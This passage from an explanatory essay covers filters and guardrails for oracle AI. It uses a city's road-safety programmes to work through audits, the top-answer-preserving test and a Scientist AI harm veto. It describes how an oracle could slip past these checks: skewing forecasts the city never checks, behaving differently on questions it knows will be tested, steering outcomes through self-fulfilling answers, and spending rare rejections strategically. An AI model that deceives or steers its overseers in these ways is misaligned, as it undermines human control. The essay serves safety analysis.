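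The asker also still chooses the goal. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that groups with opposed values, such as libertarians and communists, would each want to build different values into an AI that acts on its own, but that they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. On the city council, a party worried about deaths and a party worried about trade could likewise use the same oracle, each asking about the outcome it cares about.

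The city would lose this protection if it asked "Which programme will we be happiest with in five years?" The question is factual, but the oracle has to work out what the city wants in order to answer it. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard this as a useful feature of a sufficiently intelligent oracle, because people could use it to pursue goals they can't spell out and will only recognise when they see them.

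Finally, the filter keeps out questions that nobody could ever settle, such as whether the city ought to care more about cyclists or about shops. If people can eventually check every answer, they can audit the oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, and thoroughly checking about a thousand of the answers. People must pick those answers at random after the oracle has responded, because it might behave differently on a question that it knew they would test. If all thousand answers are right, the city can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the oracle's answers are wrong.

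Conditional questions undermine this audit because the city can't check forecasts about programmes it doesn't adopt. Twenty consultations about eight programmes each produce 160 forecasts, but the city sees at most 20 outcomes. Those outcomes come from the programmes the oracle rated highest, so they aren't a random sample. An oracle that understated the results of all the other programmes would pass the audit, unless the city sometimes adopted programmes at random.

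*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also warns that a forecast conditional on a very unlikely action can be far off even when the probabilities behind it are nearly right. A conditional probability is the chance that two things both happen, divided by the chance of the condition. Suppose the oracle gives a one in a million chance that the city adopts H, and a one in ten million chance that it adopts H and meets the target. The forecast for H is then 10%. An error of four in ten million in the second figure could raise it to 50%. If the condition is impossible, both figures are zero and the oracle can give any answer without contradicting them. The plan therefore has the system refuse questions with a contradictory or extremely improbable premise.

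Reading "if" causally avoids the division, because the oracle then works out what adopting H would cause, however unlikely the city is to adopt it. But the answer depends entirely on the oracle's model of the roads, and the city can't test the model's predictions about H without trying H.

### When the best answer survives being read

Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a test for questions whose answers people will read. They call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything:

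the answer o with the largest E[R(o) | silence] = the answer o with the largest E[R(o)]

R(o) is the reward that answer o would earn, and E is its expected value. On the left, the oracle has said nothing and people act as they would have anyway, while on the right they read the answer and react to it.

In one example, the oracle must say which company's shares will do best over the next week. Its reward falls evenly from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst. Suppose that with no announcement company P would rise by 10%, company Q by 6% and every other company by less than 4%. If being named adds three percentage points to a company's rise, naming Q would bring it only to 9%, so P is still the best answer. If being named adds five points, naming Q would bring it to 11%, ahead of P. Naming either P or Q would then earn the full reward, so the oracle could decide which of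 them does best.

A single conditional question usually passes this test. Programme A has a 50% chance whether or not anybody reads the forecast. The question fails if publishing the forecast directly changes the programme's prospects. In the ministry example, the right answer is 15% if the oracle publishes nothing, but a published forecast of 50% would also prove correct.

A full menu is harder because the test depends on the oracle's score as well as on what is true. Suppose the city grades only the forecast for the programme it adopts. If it receives no report, it adopts B as usual, so any report that gives B 25% scores best. If it reads the report and adopts the programme with the highest forecast, the best-scoring report is one that leads it to a 10% programme such as H. The menu therefore fails the test, even though the eight true answers are the same in both cases. For the menu to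 pass, the forecasts must affect the outcome only through the city's choice, and the grading must reward honesty about all eight programmes, whichever one the city adopts. The weighted lottery that Chen and colleagues propose would meet the second requirement.

The test also misses some kinds of planning. In the two-year example, the question about the junction survey passes because the accurate forecast would be 70% even if the oracle said nothing this year. But answering it required the oracle to work out next year's best choice.

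### From past facts to finished plans

The filter sorts questions into two groups, but how much of a decision the city hands over by asking them varies by degrees. Engineers who study automation commonly divide a decision into four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). An oracle never carries out an action. The table shows how the city and the oracle divide the other three functions as the city asks for more.

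| What the city asks for | Who lists the options | Who sets the goal | Who makes the selection step | Can people check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A past fact: deaths at junctions last year | The city | The city | The city | Yes, against records |
| A plain forecast: the chance of meeting the target | The city | The city | The city, though the forecast assumes a choice | Partly, once the result is in |
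| One conditional: the chance if it adopts A | The city | The city | The city | Only if it adopts A |
| A full menu: the chance under each of eight programmes | The city | The city | The city, by finding the largest number | One forecast in eight |
| A ranked menu: the eight programmes in order | The city | The city | The oracle | Hardly, since the city tries only one |
| A recommendation: which programme to adopt | The city, if it supplies a menu | The oracle, unless the city states a target | The oracle | Only against an agreed goal, by trying alternatives |
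| A plan: how to cut road deaths | The oracle | The city in outline, the oracle in detail | The oracle, at every step | Only as a whole, if the city carries it out |

A filter that allows a full menu and forbids a ranked one withholds no information, but there is some evidence that the distinction still affects how people behave. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) combined the results of 18 experiments. People did better in routine conditions when more of a task was automated, but when the automation failed, those who had relied on more of it did worse and were less aware of what was going on. These problems were most likely to appear once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

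That favours stopping at the unranked menu, where the oracle is still analysing information. The benefit may be small for the city, since a council that sees one figure of 50%, one of 25% and six of 10% will read them as a ranking anyway. The benefit would be larger if the programmes also differed in cost and side effects, because the council would then have to compare them itself.

The last row is a bigger change than adding a conditional, because with a plan the oracle fills in thousands of details that nobody has considered. In the earlier rows, people write the options themselves and know roughly what each one involves.

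Each stopping point has a drawback. A city that asks only for past facts can check nearly everything it is told, but it must do its own forecasting. A spreadsheet is enough for rebuilt junctions, but not for a new kind of crossing with no track record. With plain forecasts, the city would learn that it was about to miss its target, but not what would help. The full menu shows what would help, and a city that would otherwise have adopted B doubles its chance of success by adopting A. However, it will never be able to check seven out of eight of the forecasts it receives.

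When the city has only eight programmes and a clear target, a recommendation adds very little to the oracle's conditional answers. It helps more when the council can't say exactly what it wants, but then the oracle has to supply the goal.

Requiring people to list the options is most limiting when nobody can write a good list. A laboratory looking for a new drug may have no promising candidates to ask about, so an oracle that only assesses listed options would be of limited use. *Contest* describes a similar limitation of the safest oracle designs, which don't let people ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify what they mean. People will therefore be tempted to have another machine write the menu, in which case the eight-programme argument for safety no longer applies.

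### Asking only about harm

A narrower rule for that situation lets people or machines propose any action, but they can ask the oracle only about harm and can use the answer only to reject the action. The Scientist AI's guardrail, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, works in roughly this way. It considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the chance that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that chance is above a threshold. If the city's rule were "no programme may endanger residents in an emergency", the guardrail would have to consider slow ambulances, blocked fire engines and perhaps closed evacuation routes. The plan requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks, so that the system can't easily get round it.

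In the software patch example from *AI Safety*, the Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the chance that it will fix the original weakness. Separate software compares these estimates with thresholds set in advance. This goes slightly beyond a pure harm check, because a patch could be rejected as unlikely to fix the weakness, but it still doesn't involve comparing one patch with another.

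Bengio and colleagues define the check for the Predictor's own answers as

rise = log-odds of harm if the system releases the answer − log-odds of harm if it withholds the answer

The system withholds the answer if the rise in the log odds of harm reaches a threshold α. The city can apply the same test to its programmes if "withhold" means leaving the roads as they are. With α = 0.69, it would reject any programme that at least doubled the odds of harm. It would therefore reject one that raised the chance of a serious ambulance failure from 1% to 2%, but allow one that raised it from 30% to 45%, because the odds rise only 1.9-fold. The city might therefore want to limit the absolute increase as well.

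A veto like this has little influence on most decisions. If the oracle rejects 1% of proposals, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones, each verdict carries on average

0.01 × log₂(100) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits

Twenty decisions carry about 1.6 bits on average, compared with up to 60 bits for twenty full menus. As before, a rare decision can have a much larger effect than the average suggests. A single rejection carries 6.6 bits, and a steering oracle could save that rejection for the one programme that mattered, or could approve a disastrous programme.

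The low figure also depends on how the city uses the veto. Suppose it submits its eight programmes in a fixed order and adopts the first that passes. The oracle could then pick any programme by rejecting every one before it, which brings its influence back up to 3 bits. The city can limit this influence to 1 bit by adopting a fixed default after a single rejection. It can also monitor how often the oracle rejects programmes.

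The city must also see only a pass or a fail. If it saw the chance of harm for all eight programmes and took the lowest, it would be choosing from a menu again, with a different goal. Defining harm as missing the city's target can have the same effect, because the answers would be 50% for A, 75% for B and 90% for the rest, which are the original forecasts subtracted from 100%.

People therefore have to name a harm that is separate from the goal, and Bengio and colleagues leave this moral judgement to them. They concede that defining harm well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. Nothing trains the Predictor to get around it. But if another powerful AI writes the proposals, it may search for plans that do harm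 in ways the definition misses.

The guardrail also rests on the assumption that withholding is the cautious option. On roads where 61 people die each year, rejecting a good programme can lead to deaths it would have prevented. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that a system choosing actions needs a safe default to fall back on. Mistaken rejections are hard to discover, because the city never sees what the rejected programme would have done. An accident will sometimes reveal a mistaken approval, but this may take years if the harm is rare.

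Small risks can also add up. Seven approved programmes that each multiplied the odds of an ambulance failure by 1.9 would together raise its chance from 1% to about 47%. Bengio and colleagues set a second limit on the total risk from all the released answers, but they also assume that it is met, because checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee it.

The main drawback of a veto is that it doesn't help find a good option. A city that would have chosen B still chooses B, with a 25% chance of success, unless B turns out to be dangerous. The city can get that help by using the menu to choose a programme, then screening the winner with a pass-or-fail check. Picking the highest forecast also tends to bring in harmful side effects that the original question left out, so the check is especially useful at that point, although it catches only the side effects that somebody thought to name.
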